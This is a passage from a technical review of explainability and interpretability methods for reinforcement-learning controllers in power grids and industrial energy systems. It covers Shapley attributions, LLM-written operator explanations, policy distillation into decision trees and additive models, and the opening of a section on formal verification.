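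A sum of shares loses some information. Line loading alone adds 0.4 and topology alone adds 0.2, and the remaining 0.2 appears only when the policy has both. The Shapley value splits that remainder equally, so an operator sees 0.5 for line loading and 0.3 for topology and can't tell that part of the case for the move depends on the combination. A grid engineer would expect this dependence, since an overload calls for a busbar move only if the busbars are arranged so that the move helps.

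Agreeing on *v* is also hard. A neural network needs a number for every input, so an analyst can't leave the topology blank. *ReShap* (2026) points out that a trained policy is generally undefined for partial inputs, and that crude masking can create states unlike any the policy met in training. SHAP therefore defines the score "with only the line loading known" as the policy's average score over states where the loading is 1.10 and the topology varies. The result depends on which states go into the average. A loading of 1.10 will probably get a large share if the reference states are quiet nights, and a smaller one if they are winter evenings when the line is always heavily loaded. Both shares are correct, but they measure the loading's effect against different baselines. A company that asks a supplier for Shapley values should therefore also specify the reference states.

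It should also specify which output to explain. Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, separate three possibilities:

- **Behaviour:** how much each input changes the probability that the policy chooses this action.
- **Outcome:** how much each input contributes to the reward the controller can expect from here on, if the policy would have to choose its present action without that input.
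- **Prediction:** how much each input changes an estimate of that future reward.

The wind forecast could have a small share in the controller's decisions and a large one in its performance, for instance if it rarely changes a decision but prevents a serious mistake when it does.

### Estimating the shares when there are many inputs

Two inputs give four sets to evaluate. The number doubles with each further input, and a real controller has dozens or thousands. The voltage controller in *XRL-LLM* (2026), a study that turns attributions into text for operators, has 37 inputs and so about 137 billion sets. Lundberg and Lee's KernelSHAP estimates the shares from a small sample:

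1. An engineer chooses reference states, for example a few dozen from ordinary operation.
2. The software draws a random set of inputs to treat as known. It keeps those at their present values and fills in the rest from the reference states.
3. It runs the policy on these artificial states and averages the output, which gives an estimate of *v*(*S*).
4. After repeating this for many sets, it fits a weighted linear regression that predicts *v*(*S*) from which inputs were known. The coefficients are the estimated Shapley values.

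The weights make the regression recover Shapley values instead of some other set of shares. A set of size |*S*| gets the weight

(*n* − 1) / [ C(*n*, |*S*|) × |*S*| × (*n* − |*S*|) ]

where C(*n*, |*S*|) is the number of sets of that size. Very small and very large sets weigh most, since they show what an input does almost alone or on top of nearly everything else. The empty and the full set get infinite weight, so the regression has to match them exactly. In the busbar example, it must start at 0.1 and end at 0.9, so the two coefficients must add up to 0.8. The single-input scores suggest 0.4 and 0.2, and the best fit spreads the missing 0.2 equally, which again gives 0.5 and 0.3.

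Step 2 usually treats the inputs as independent, so it can combine a line loading of 1.10 with power-plant outputs that could never produce that loading. Such combinations are one reason attributions can be misleading.

Sampling also adds error to the attributions. *Improving KernelSHAP* (Covert, 2020) presents ways to detect when the estimates have converged and to calculate their uncertainty. A grid company could reasonably ask for that uncertainty with every attribution, because a ranking of 0.31 over 0.29 means little if each number could be off by 0.05. XRL-LLM used 80 samples for its 37 inputs and reports no uncertainty for the attribution shares.

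The sampling has to start again for every new state. Beechey and Şimşek instead train a second neural network to predict the Shapley values for any state directly. Repeated explanations then take less computation, and engineers can update them as the policy changes. They prove that the method recovers the exact values, but the proof assumes a sufficiently expressive network trained to the best possible solution. A company using this method would have two neural networks to check.

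### Other ways to explain a decision

**LIME**, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, answers the question "Close to the present state, which measurements push the controller towards this move, and which push against it?" The software makes many slightly altered copies of the present state, runs the policy on each, and fits a simple model to the results, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. It chooses the simple model *g* that minimises

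*L*(*f*, *g*, *π*) + *Ω*(*g*)

where *L* measures how badly *g* imitates the policy *f* near the present state, *π* sets what counts as near, and *Ω* penalises complexity, for example by allowing only six inputs. The result might be that higher loading favours the busbar move and a falling wind forecast counts against it.

KernelSHAP is a version of LIME with the weights described above. LIME's usual weights are rules of thumb, and Lundberg and Lee show that the resulting shares can fail to add up to the output or can violate consistency. But LIME directly estimates how well the simple model fits, and an operator's display could show this estimate. A poor fit would warn the operator that no short list of factors describes the policy near this state. In 2016, LIME took under three seconds on a laptop to explain one prediction of a model with 1,000 decision trees, and about ten minutes for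 a large image network. Control policies can be much smaller (XRL-LLM's has two layers of 64 neurons), so computing time should rarely be a problem for congestion management.

**Integrated gradients**, which *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced, suits the question "What has changed since the grid was in a state where the controller would have done nothing, and how much did each change matter?" Someone has to choose that reference state, *x′*. The software then moves in a straight line from *x′* to the present state *x* and keeps track of how sensitive the output is to each input along the way. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) gives the share of input *i* as

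(*xᵢ* − *x′ᵢ*) × ∫₀¹ [ ∂*f*(*x′* + *α*(*x* − *x′*)) / ∂*xᵢ* ] d*α*

If the line loading rises from 0.80 to 1.10 and the score changes by 1.5 per unit of loading on average along the path, the loading's share is 0.30 × 1.5 = 0.45. The shares of all the inputs add up to the difference in score between the two states, provided the score varies smoothly.

The method needs access to the network's gradients, so a company that buys a sealed product would depend on its supplier to run the analysis. In a power grid, part of the calculation may also concern states the grid could never be in, because points on a straight line between two valid states don't have to obey the equations of alternating-current power flow. Like Shapley values, the method reduces a decision to one number per input. Its inventors acknowledge that they had not addressed interactions between inputs or the logic the network uses.

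**Permutation importance** measures how much a controller's overall performance depends on each input, but it can't explain an individual recommendation. An engineer replays a year of operation in the simulator with one input shuffled, say the wind forecast, so that each value comes from a random other time. If the controller then keeps the grid running for 70% of the period instead of 92%, it depends heavily on that forecast. Repeating the test for each input produces a ranking, which operators could use to decide which sensor faults justify switching the controller off.

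Butt and colleagues used a related method, removing one input at a time, retraining each controller without it, and comparing the rewards. Retraining gives up the advantage of leaving the controller unchanged, and the comparison instead measures how well a newly trained controller could do without the input. The results were erratic. Without humidity readings, the reward of the best policy fell from 568 to 33, but that of the second-best rose from 223 to 342. The table gives one reward per case and no spread over repeated training runs, so chance in training could explain much of these differences.

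**Counterfactual explanations** describe what would have to be different for the controller to recommend something else. For the busbar move, the explanation might be that the controller would have recommended no action if the loading had been below 1.04. An operator can compare that threshold with the meter's accuracy. A meter error of 0.01 would not change this recommendation, but it could if the threshold were 1.095. The idea goes back to *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017), which discusses explanations that help people understand a decision, contest it or get a different one in future.

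XRL-LLM describes the main difficulty for power systems, which is that standard methods change inputs without checking that the new state is physically possible. Nobody can lower the flow on one line while everything else on the grid stays the same. A usable counterfactual would have to change something real, such as a power plant's output, and recalculate the power flow. Saulières notes that counterfactuals are under-represented in research on reinforcement learning.

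### From attributions to text for operators

In 2022, Zhang and colleagues applied Deep SHAP to a reinforcement-learning controller that disconnects consumers from the grid in an emergency. Deep SHAP approximates Shapley values by passing shares backwards through a network's layers, which is faster than treating the network as a black box. XRL-LLM credits the study with pioneering this approach in power systems, but notes that it presented the attributions only as raw numbers and did not check them against a physical simulation.

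The controller in XRL-LLM works on a slower and easier problem. It regulates voltage on a simulated local network with 33 buses, the points where lines and consumers connect. It reads the 33 voltages and the settings of four devices, then picks one of nine actions, such as switching on a capacitor bank to raise the voltage nearby. Over 50 episodes, it reduced the number of buses outside the voltage limits by 90.5% and cleared every violation in 58% of them.

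After each decision, KernelSHAP estimates the shares. The software passes the three largest to a language model, GPT-4o-mini, together with the voltages, the chosen action and background information on the network, the devices and the legal voltage limits. The language model then writes about 60 words on the situation, the reason for the action, the expected effect and what to keep watching. The study compared these texts with two simpler displays in 30 scenarios, on a scale from 1 to 5:

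| What an operator would see | Accuracy | Actionability | Average of four criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three raw SHAP values | 2.82 | 1.64 | 2.46 |
| Sentences from a fixed template | 3.32 | 2.35 | 3.09 |
| Text from the language model | 4.12 | 4.29 | 4.13 |

GPT-4o-mini both wrote the texts and scored them, and no operator took part. In earlier work on text summaries, scores from this kind of automated judge correlated at about 0.51 with human ratings. The table is reasonable evidence that raw SHAP values make a poor display, which few people would dispute, but weak evidence that the texts would help anyone in a control room.

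It is also unclear how much of each text explains the policy. In 15 scenarios with critical load, the average score was 2.80 when the language model had no background information and 4.23 when it had all of it, although the policy and its attributions were the same. Most of the improvement therefore came from general knowledge about power systems. The language model used this knowledge to construct a plausible engineering reason for the action, which may not be why the policy chose it.

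The constructed reason can also be wrong. One of the study's examples recommends a capacitor bank at bus 24, which it describes as downstream of bus 17, as local support for low voltage at bus 17. In the standard version of this 33-bus network, the two buses are on separate branches, so the support would not be local. An operator who knew the network would notice the error, but a new colleague or an outside auditor might not.

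The study also checks the attributions physically. It changes the load at the bus with the largest attribution share to bring its voltage closer to normal, recalculates the power flow for the whole network and checks whether the policy picks a different action. With critical load, the policy did so in 86% of cases. Repeating the test for each of the top three inputs gave an average of 52% with light load and 81% with critical load. Recalculating the power flow avoids impossible states, which is an improvement on most tests of this kind. But changing the load at one bus also shifts the voltages at others, so a different action doesn't prove that the policy was responding to that particular voltage.

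In a separate comparison, SHAP scored 65% on this check, against 53% for LIME and 46% for plain gradients, which measure how much a tiny change in each input would alter the output. Butt and colleagues rejected SHAP for their battery controller because a policy's decisions depend on sequences of states and actions, which they say makes the attributions unstable. They report no test of this. The objection is weaker for single choices, because a policy that chooses an action from the present state is a function of that state, so the Shapley values of each choice are well defined. But Shapley values for one step won't answer a question about a sequence, such as why a controller started charging a battery at 3 a.m. in preparation for the morning.

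*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies for Power Grid Operations*, a paper for the Italian conference Ital-IA 2025, reports experiments on safety rather than explanation, despite its title. Marzari, Leofante and Marchesini trained controllers to adjust generators on a simulated grid with six substations, with 50 runs for each method. They found that periodically restarting training from states in which the controller had acted unsafely improved the reward and reduced violations of a limit at 95% of line capacity. They call explainability an open challenge and plan to work on counterfactual explanations, which they had not yet tested on the grid.

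### An industrial example

Bezold, Wagner and colleagues (2025) made the most careful use of several methods together in *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control*. They trained a controller in simulation for three air compressors that supply a tool manufacturer, then tested it on demand recorded at the plant. On a representative day, it used about 4% less energy than the installed controller and kept the pressure under the limit of 8 bar.

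They then examined the policy in three ways. First, they held the pressure fixed, raised the forecast demand step by step and plotted the response. With several compressors, the output rose in jumps as more machines came on, much as a human scheduler would arrange it. Second, they calculated gradients for 800 random states. Third, they calculated SHAP values for 120 states against 1,024 reference states. Both methods ranked pressure first and usually ranked the demand forecast second, as an engineer would hope. In one set-up, however, SHAP ranked the current level of one compressor above the forecast, while the gradients ranked it below. Both rankings may be right, because the methods measure different things, but a company that used only one method would not have known about the disagreement.

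Bezold and colleagues also explained a controller that had completed only five rounds of training. SHAP now ranked the compressor level first, ahead of pressure. They conclude that explanations are informative only if the policy is already reasonably good. But an engineer could reasonably see a ranking that makes no physical sense as a useful warning before commissioning. The warning works only if people already know what a sensible ranking looks like, which is easy for three compressors but much harder for a transmission grid with thousands of inputs.

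### What has reached control rooms

None of these studies reports a control room that uses post-hoc explanations of a learned controller's actions. The methods have got this far:

| Method | Most advanced use in these studies |
|---|---|
| SHAP | Simulated voltage control; compressor control on recorded factory data |
| LIME | Comparison with SHAP on the simulated voltage controller |
| Plain gradients | The same comparison, and the compressor controller |
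| Integrated gradients | General machine-learning research, with no grid controller |
| Permutation importance | No direct use; Butt and colleagues retrained without each input |
| Counterfactuals | Physical check in XRL-LLM; planned work by Marzari and colleagues |

Grid researchers also use SHAP on forecasts, which are easier to explain because they involve no sequence of actions. Abubakkar, Debnath and Mia (2026), in *Interpretable Physics-Informed Load Forecasting for U.S. Grid Resilience*, combine SHAP with a neural network that predicts demand in extreme weather. *Explainability-Driven Feature Engineering for Mid-Term Electricity Load Forecasting in ERCOT's SCENT Region* (2025) uses SHAP to choose better inputs for forecasts in part of Texas. Neither paper describes a tool in operation.

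ERCOT has written more about explanation methods than most grid operators, but mainly about their potential uses. It lists SHAP, LIME and counterfactuals as emerging techniques, and says that problems with interpretability and explainability are part of why AI adoption has been slow. In a February 2025 case study, Tirupati and Fu say explanations "can provide insights" into how weather, time of day and prices affect large flexible loads, such as cryptocurrency mines. They don't say that anyone at ERCOT was using such explanations. Woodfin (2026) told ERCOT's board in *System Operations Update* that staff had used the battery and cryptocurrency forecasts for general awareness since June 2025, but did not mention explanation tools.

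The forecast for large flexible loads would be a sensible place to start. In what ERCOT calls a typical week, its average error was about 5% in the morning and 16% in the evening. Attributions could help engineers find which inputs the models rely on when their forecasts are wrong. SHAP is convenient here because the main forecast averages seven models, so its Shapley values are the average of theirs.

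ERCOT's white paper also says that the models are retrained every day on the previous 240 hours of data. An explanation of Monday's forecast therefore describes models that are replaced on Tuesday. To recalculate that explanation a month later, an investigator would need the reference states as well as Monday's models and inputs.

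## The case for controllers that can be read directly

If people can read a controller's rule, an investigator can look up the part that applied to a decision instead of estimating afterwards which inputs drove it. Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that high-stakes decisions should rest on models people can read, not on black boxes with explanations attached. The usual reply is that readable models perform worse. Two studies from 2026 measured the difference in performance for energy controllers, one on a small simulated grid and one on an offshore wind farm.

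### Rudin's argument

Many explanation methods fit a second, simpler model to the black box. Rudin points out that this second model must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the black box everywhere, the company could discard the black box and use the simple model. An explanation that agrees with a controller in 90% of states is wrong in the other 10%, and an operator considering the busbar move can't tell whether the current state is one of them. The objection applies directly to LIME but less directly to Shapley values, which don't try to reproduce the controller's rule. Rudin would call results that only show how outputs vary with inputs "summaries of predictions", a term that fits Shapley values well.

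A second model can also match the output while relying on different inputs. ProPublica journalists fitted a linear model to COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict reoffending, and concluded that the score depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race, because age and criminal history correlate with race in the data. On a grid, the hour of the day correlates with demand, so an explanation could attribute a decision to the hour even though the policy based it on demand.

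Operators also have information that the controller lacks. Suppose a maintenance crew is working beside the line that would take the extra flow after the busbar move. If the controller's rule is readable, the operator can see that its conditions don't include the crew's presence and can allow for it. Rudin argues that with a black box, it is very hard to judge how much such outside information should change the recommendation.

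Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy requires opacity. Simple models often perform about as well as complex ones when data are structured and the inputs have a clear meaning, as grid measurements do. One of Rudin's projects predicted electrical grid failures across New York City from trouble tickets, manhole inspections and cable accounts going back to the 1890s. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. Reading the models helped the team find errors in the data and false assumptions about how the data arose, and fixing these significantly improved the predictions. In the end, the most accurate models were short and had meaningful inputs.

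Many different models usually fit a finite dataset almost equally well. Rudin calls these the Rashomon set and argues that a large set probably contains a model simple enough to read. The argument is weaker for learned controllers, because a simulator can produce as much data as an engineer wants, which leaves fewer models that fit almost equally well. But several switching actions can often relieve the same overload, so there may still be many good policies.

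A wrong forecast of one cable failure doesn't affect the next cable, but a wrong switching action changes the state in which the controller acts next. Small errors in a simplified policy can therefore accumulate. Rudin's examples are all predictions, so they don't show how much performance a readable controller would lose.

### What readability costs

Even for predictions, the evidence for a trade-off between accuracy and readability is mixed. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a comparison on 16 drug-research tasks in which opaque models were more accurate, but by a limited margin. It also cites a study of public-policy problems that found no direct trade-off. That study did not find interpretable models inherently easier to explain either, which suggests that readability should not be judged by model type alone.

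How much performance a controller loses when it is made readable varies widely between tasks. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, converted ten neural policies into decision trees with up to 1,024 leaves. On simple tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, the trees scored about as well as the networks. On two of the three simulated robots they scored far lower, with 5,023 points against 8,898 on one and 1,815 against 3,917 on the other. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, fitted roughly 40,000 small policies to tasks from classic control, robotics and video games, and found no type of model that gave the best balance of reward and readability on every task. In energy, the tree that imitated the battery controller of Butt and colleagues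 kept only about a twentieth of the gain.

A company therefore has to build a readable controller and compare it with the black box. Rudin proposes two rules that would encourage this. The stricter one would ban a black box wherever a readable model performs equally well. The milder one would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how well readable methods do on the same task. A grid company could write the milder rule into a procurement contract. The stricter rule works only if someone has looked hard for a readable model, and Rudin acknowledges that finding one takes more computing and expertise. A supplier that profits from a secret model has little reason to make the effort.

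### How policy distillation works

Engineers can train a readable policy directly, or they can train an opaque policy and then fit a simpler model to imitate it, which is called policy distillation. Saulières counts 54 works on training readable policies directly, though some are only loosely about readability, and 34 on distillation. Half of the distillation studies use decision trees.

A decision tree is a series of questions that ends in an action. A tiny invented one for the overloaded line might read:

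- Is the line's loading above 0.95? If not, do nothing.
- If it is, does the second line share its busbar? If so, move the second line to the other busbar.
- If the second line is already on the other busbar, ask a power plant to reduce its output.

This tree has two questions and three endings, called leaves. Researchers count questions and leaves together as nodes, so it has five.

Distillation into a tree takes four steps:

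1. **Train a teacher.** Engineers train a neural policy in a simulator and don't worry about whether anyone can read it.
2. **Collect its decisions in stressed states.** They run the teacher and record each state with the action it chose. A grid is calm most of the time, so they may keep only states in which some line is near its limit. Otherwise most of the examples would concern situations that need no action.
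3. **Fit a small model.** A standard algorithm builds a tree, up to a set number of leaves, that predicts the teacher's action from the state.
4. **Test the small model in closed loop.** The tree now runs the simulated grid itself, and each action affects the next state. Agreement with the teacher isn't enough, because a tree could agree in 99% of states and cause a blackout in one of the others.

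If step 2 covers only the teacher's own runs, the tree gets no examples of how to recover from its own mistakes. The DAgger algorithm addresses this. It runs the current tree in the simulator, records what the teacher would have done in each state, and fits a new tree to all the examples so far. In Kohler and colleagues' tests, this worked better than copying the teacher's runs alone.

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, added weights for critical states. Their method, VIPER, is the origin of distilled tree policies that software can verify. A state *s* gets the weight

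*ℓ*(*s*) = *V*\*(*s*) − min*ₐ* *Q*\*(*s*, *a*)

where *V*\*(*s*) is the reward the teacher can expect from *s* onwards, and *Q*\*(*s*, *a*) is the expected reward if the controller takes action *a* first and then follows the teacher. Suppose the reward is the number of steps the grid keeps running. On a quiet night, the teacher might expect 900 more steps and the worst action might still leave 880, so the weight is 20. With the line at 1.10, the figures might be 900 and 5, which gives 895. VIPER then draws the second state about 45 times as often when it fits the tree, so more of the tree's branches deal with situations where a mistake is expensive. On the video game Pong, VIPER needed 769 nodes to play perfectly, while DAgger needed 7,967.

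Smaller trees are also easier to check by machine and to repair. On a simplified version of Pong, verification software found a starting position from which VIPER's 31-node tree could lose. Bastani and colleagues added a node at the top of the tree to handle that position, ran the check again and proved that the new tree never loses. The original neural network did not lose from that position, but they could not tell whether it had other weaknesses.

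*Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) shows that VIPER doesn't find the smallest possible trees. Training a tree directly may do better than having it imitate a network. Vos and Verwer (2024), in *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, found direct training competitive with imitation. Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, argue that it also avoids the loss of performance from converting a network into a tree. Trees from their method, SYMPOL, averaged 50.5 nodes after pruning, according to *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026).

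### A 100-leaf tree for a small grid

*Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (Dmitruka and Freivalds, 2026) applied distillation to a 14-substation grid in Grid2Op, with 219 possible actions. The teacher's choices were recorded only in states where at least one line's loading was above 0.85. The resulting tree has 100 leaves, and its longest path has 18 questions. In test states, it picked the teacher's first choice 78.3% of the time and one of the teacher's top three 99.9% of the time.

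They then ran each controller through 100 three-week episodes that they had kept out of training:

| Controller | Average share of the three weeks survived | Episodes completed |
|---|---|---|
| No action | 26% | 3 |
| Neural teacher | 64% | 37 |
| 100-leaf tree | 78% | 59 |
| Forest of 100 larger trees | 78% | 59 |

The forest has more than 190,000 nodes, so nobody could read it, and it did no better than the single tree.

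The tree probably beat its teacher because the teacher was weak. Dmitruka and Freivalds trained the teacher for only 200,000 steps, and its predictions of future reward explained only about 15% of the variation. The teacher also chose partly at random among actions it rated similarly, whereas the tree always takes the same action in the same state. They report no run in which the teacher always took its top-rated action, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from removing this randomness. Zetto and colleagues' search-based controller did far better on another 14-substation test grid. The tests differ, but the gap suggests that much better teachers are possible, and these could be harder to imitate.

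The task was also simpler than choosing among 219 actions, because in stressed states the teacher mostly chose two, one that rearranges substation 8 and one that rearranges substation 3. A single leaf near the top of the tree covers 89.6% of the samples and recommends the change at substation 8. Some Grid2Op actions set a substation to a fixed arrangement, and *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey of topology controllers, notes that repeating such an action changes nothing. If the substation 8 action is of this type, the tree's main rule may just put the substation in one arrangement and leave it there. An engineer could test that fixed arrangement without any machine learning, but the study doesn't include this baseline.

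Using permutation importance, Dmitruka and Freivalds found that the tree's teacher depended most on the loading of one line, while the tree depended most on which busbar a particular piece of equipment was connected to. They think this may make the tree easier to audit, because operators also think about switching in terms of what connects where. But a rule about busbar positions may work badly when the same arrangement occurs with different flows. It could recommend the busbar move whether the loading is 0.90 or 1.10.

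If a company runs the tree itself, the difference in inputs is part of the new controller, and engineers can examine it. Keeping the neural network and showing operators the tree as an explanation would mislead them, much as Rudin says ProPublica's model misled people about COMPAS.

Readability did not make the tree safe either. In one episode, it completed all three weeks but briefly drove a line's loading above 1.2. Grid2Op permits temporary overloads, so the episode counts as a success, though control-room operators might well consider it an incident. In another episode, all four controllers failed at around the same time. Dmitruka and Freivalds describe the tree as a candidate for decision support and say that a real deployment would need hard limits on its actions, contingency checks and a conservative fallback.

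### An additive model for a wind farm

*Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (Bruninx, Verstraeten and colleagues, 2026) uses data from Norther, a 370-megawatt offshore wind farm in Belgium. A wind farm sells its forecast output a day ahead, then pays or receives an imbalance price for any deviation. When the grid has a surplus, the price can turn negative, and the farm can save money and help the grid by producing less. Nobody knows the final price until the 15-minute settlement period is over.

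The teacher is a neural policy that decides every minute how far to deviate from the schedule. It has five inputs: the latest price estimate, a forecast of the grid's imbalance, the farm's accumulated deviation in the current period, its estimated forecast error, and the minute within the period. Bruninx and colleagues distilled it into an explainable boosting machine, which adds up separate effects:

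*E*[*y*] = *β*₀ + Σ *fᵢ*(*zᵢ*) + Σ *fᵢⱼ*(*zᵢ*, *zⱼ*)

Here *E*[*y*] is the predicted action and *β*₀ is a constant. Each *fᵢ* is a curve showing the effect of one input *zᵢ*, and each *fᵢⱼ* is a heat map showing the joint effect of two inputs. The algorithm builds these effects from many small trees, but people only need to read the plots. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) compared 16 readable methods on 216 datasets and found that explainable boosting machines were among the most accurate at predicting numerical values.

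In one example, the model cuts output by 35.2 megawatts, and a chart shows how much each effect contributed. These contributions are the terms the model adds up to calculate its action, so unlike Shapley values, they need no reference states or sampling, and the joint effects stay visible.

Bruninx and colleagues also wanted a market expert to be able to justify every effect to the grid company and the wind farm's operator. The full model contained five curves and all ten possible pairs. One curve raised output when the farm had already produced more than scheduled in the current period, and lowered it when the farm had produced less. This makes sense while the farm is holding back output, because it continues the existing strategy. But if the deviation comes from a bad wind forecast, the curve pushes output further in the direction of the error, whatever the grid needs. Bruninx and colleagues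 replaced this curve with a joint effect of accumulated deviation and forecast error. The final model has one curve and six pairs.

In a further version, they gave more weight to decisions with more money at stake. The table shows the average imbalance cost over a six-month test, in euros per installed megawatt per settlement period:

| Controller | Cost | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| No control | 3.22 | |
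| Price threshold, common in industry | 1.47 | 54% |
| Decision tree with three levels of questions | 0.75 | 77% |
| Additive model, justifiable effects only | 0.63 | 80% |
| The same, weighted by value | 0.58 | 82% |
| Additive model, all effects | 0.36 | 89% |
| Neural teacher | 0.21 | 93% |

Replacing the neural network with the full additive model made the controller readable and raised the cost by 0.15. Restricting that model to effects experts could justify raised the cost by more, a further 0.27 (0.63 − 0.36), which made the cost reduction about 8 percentage points smaller. For a 370-megawatt farm, the restriction costs about €100 every 15 minutes, or roughly €1.8 million over the six months. Weighting by value recovered 0.05, although the full model might have gained from the same weighting.

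It is hard to say whether the restriction was worth €1.8 million. The effects that experts rejected may have been accidents that happened to pay off during the test, or real patterns that nobody recognised. Bruninx and colleagues kept one odd effect after looking into it. For price estimates between −150 and −200 euros per megawatt-hour, the model cuts output much more sharply than just outside that range. In the data, the final price was more likely to be negative when the estimate fell in this range, possibly because other companies' controllers react only below a certain threshold. Whether experts find an effect justifiable therefore depends partly on how long they are prepared to investigate it.

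The three-level decision tree deserves more attention than it gets in the study. It has at most eight leaves, fits on a page, and scores within 5 points of the best justifiable model. Bruninx and colleagues tested both in a simulation based on real data, not on the wind farm itself. The task also has only five inputs, and most mistakes would cost money without endangering equipment.

### How large a tree can a person check?

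Rudin cites psychological research suggesting that people can handle about seven items at once, give or take two. The wind farm model's seven effects are within that limit and a tree with 100 leaves is not, but how much of a tree someone has to read depends on their task. Kohler and colleagues distinguish between working out a single decision and reading the whole policy. An operator who wants to know why Dmitruka and Freivalds' tree recommends a move has to follow only one path, with at most 18 questions and usually far fewer. An engineer who has to approve the tree must read all 100 paths and look for combinations of conditions that should never lead to the recommended action. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) similarly argues that software can always list the conditions behind an action in a VIPER tree, but a person can't work through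 a deep one.

Harder tasks tend to need larger trees. Bastani and colleagues needed 3 nodes to balance a pole on a moving cart, 769 for Pong and 9,757 for a simulated running robot. The robot's tree scored 4,014 points against its teacher's 4,189, but it is hardly easier for a person to read than a neural network.

Pruning can shrink a tree after distillation. Ringer and Tokic's method removes the least-visited branches, runs the policy again and keeps the cut only if the reward stays above a set minimum. The sequence of cuts shows an auditor how the tree was simplified and how each cut affected the reward. On one task, landing a simulated spacecraft, the 1,024-leaf tree achieved 90% of its teacher's reward and a 32-leaf version achieved 78%. Versions with about 120 leaves did worse than the 32-leaf one, achieving 52% to 62%. Rewards varied so much between episodes that a company shouldn't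 choose a tree size from a single run.

Cutting the least-visited branches is risky for a power grid, where one of them may be the branch for an emergency. Ringer and Tokic found that some rarely visited branches were crucial, so they check the reward after each cut. But that check protects an emergency branch only if the test episodes include the emergency.

None of these studies measured whether people can check a tree. Ringer and Tokic use the number of leaves as a stand-in for readability, but acknowledge that a larger tree with clear conditions may be easier to read than a smaller one. Kohler and colleagues use computing time and file size. Some neural networks scored as more readable by file size than trees with a similar number of parameters. A grid company could get better evidence fairly cheaply by planting a few dangerous rules in a tree and counting how many the company's engineers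 find.

### Would this work on a full-size grid?

The number of possible actions rises steeply with substation size. *RL2Grid* counts 55 possible switching actions for a substation that connects a total of seven lines, generators and loads. Each further line roughly doubles the number, and a single large substation can have more than 65,000. In the survey of topology controllers, the 14-substation grid has 178 substation actions, a grid with 36 substations has 66,810, and one with 118 has 72,957. Most of the increase therefore comes from very large substations rather than from the number of substations.

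A tree with 100 leaves can recommend at most 100 different actions, far fewer than the 72,957 available on the 118-substation grid. Neural controllers for that grid don't use the full set either. Their designers usually keep between 0.4% and 2.8% of the actions, mostly by running simulations and selecting the ones that help most often. One of them kept 500 actions. A tree that used all 500 would need at least 500 leaves, and probably several times that, since the same action can be right in different situations. If a few actions dominated, as they did on the small grid, 100 leaves might be enough.

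More inputs also make the problem harder. Dmitruka and Freivalds' tree could draw on about 170 inputs, judging by the grid's size and the measurements they list. A grid that covers one region of the 118-substation network has 1,429 inputs, according to *Managing power grids through topology actions* (2023). In Kohler and colleagues' tests, the number of inputs best predicted how readable a good policy could be, and none of their small policies solved a game with 180 inputs. Dmitruka and Freivalds' result on the small grid is more encouraging, perhaps because only a few of its inputs mattered.

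Finding a learned controller worth distilling may be just as difficult. *Learning Topology Actions for Power Grid Control* (2025) reports scores on the 118-substation grid, where doing nothing earns 0 and completing every episode earns 80. Two versions of an earlier learned controller scored 37.1 and 39.4. A greedy controller, which simulates the available actions and picks the one with the best immediate result, scored 37.9. On the regional grid with 1,429 inputs, a learned controller did only slightly better than an advanced rule-based one. When the lead is this small, a company may not need distillation, because engineers can already state the logic of a greedy or rule-based controller.

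A company could also divide its grid into regions and distil a small decision tree for each, though engineers would then have to check how the trees affect one another. The survey describes a neural controller that divides the grid this way, using regional policies and a coordinator, but only on grids with 5 and 14 substations.

Real grids also change. When the company rebuilds a substation, a question in the tree about which busbar a line is on may lose its meaning, and engineers then have to distil a new tree. The new tree could look quite different because, as Rudin acknowledges, a small change in the data can lead an algorithm to a completely different model of similar accuracy, so somebody would have to read the whole tree again. A week of reading may be reasonable for a controller that the company updates once a year, but not for one that it retrains every day, as ERCOT does with its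 forecasting models.

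## The case for enforcing limits on an opaque controller

Engineers can read every rule in Dmitruka and Freivalds' decision tree, yet in one episode it still drove a line's loading above 1.2. Someone mainly concerned with protecting the line might therefore ask for an enforced limit instead of a readable controller. Too much current overheats equipment, whatever the reason for the action that raised it. A company that could guarantee that its limits hold would have dealt with the worst danger, and could then use whichever controller performs best.

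Grid companies already enforce limits on human operators. An operator switches lines based on experience, and if the current still gets too high, a relay disconnects the line regardless of the operator's reasons. Limits also work at any speed, so they suit emergency control. A guarantee that the limits hold covers untested states, whereas a Shapley value describes one decision in one state.

Engineers can try to guarantee that an opaque controller respects the grid's limits by proving before use that its output always stays within them, or by adding a component that intercepts harmful actions during operation. Either guarantee depends on an accurate grid model and a list of the limits that matter.

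### How verification works

Verification starts from a precise property:

for every input *x* in a set *X*, the output *f*(*x*) lies in a safe set *F*

For a grid, *X* might contain every combination of loads between 60% and 100% of their nominal values, and *F* every set of voltages and flows within the limits. A verifier has to cover all of *X*, whereas testing checks only some of its points, and even a million tests leave gaps between them.

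An invented voltage controller is small enough to verify by hand. Engineers often express voltage in per unit, as a fraction of its nominal value, and the limits here are 0.95 and 1.05. At voltage *x*, the controller takes the action

*a* = 2·ReLU(1 − *x*) − 2·ReLU(*x* − 1)

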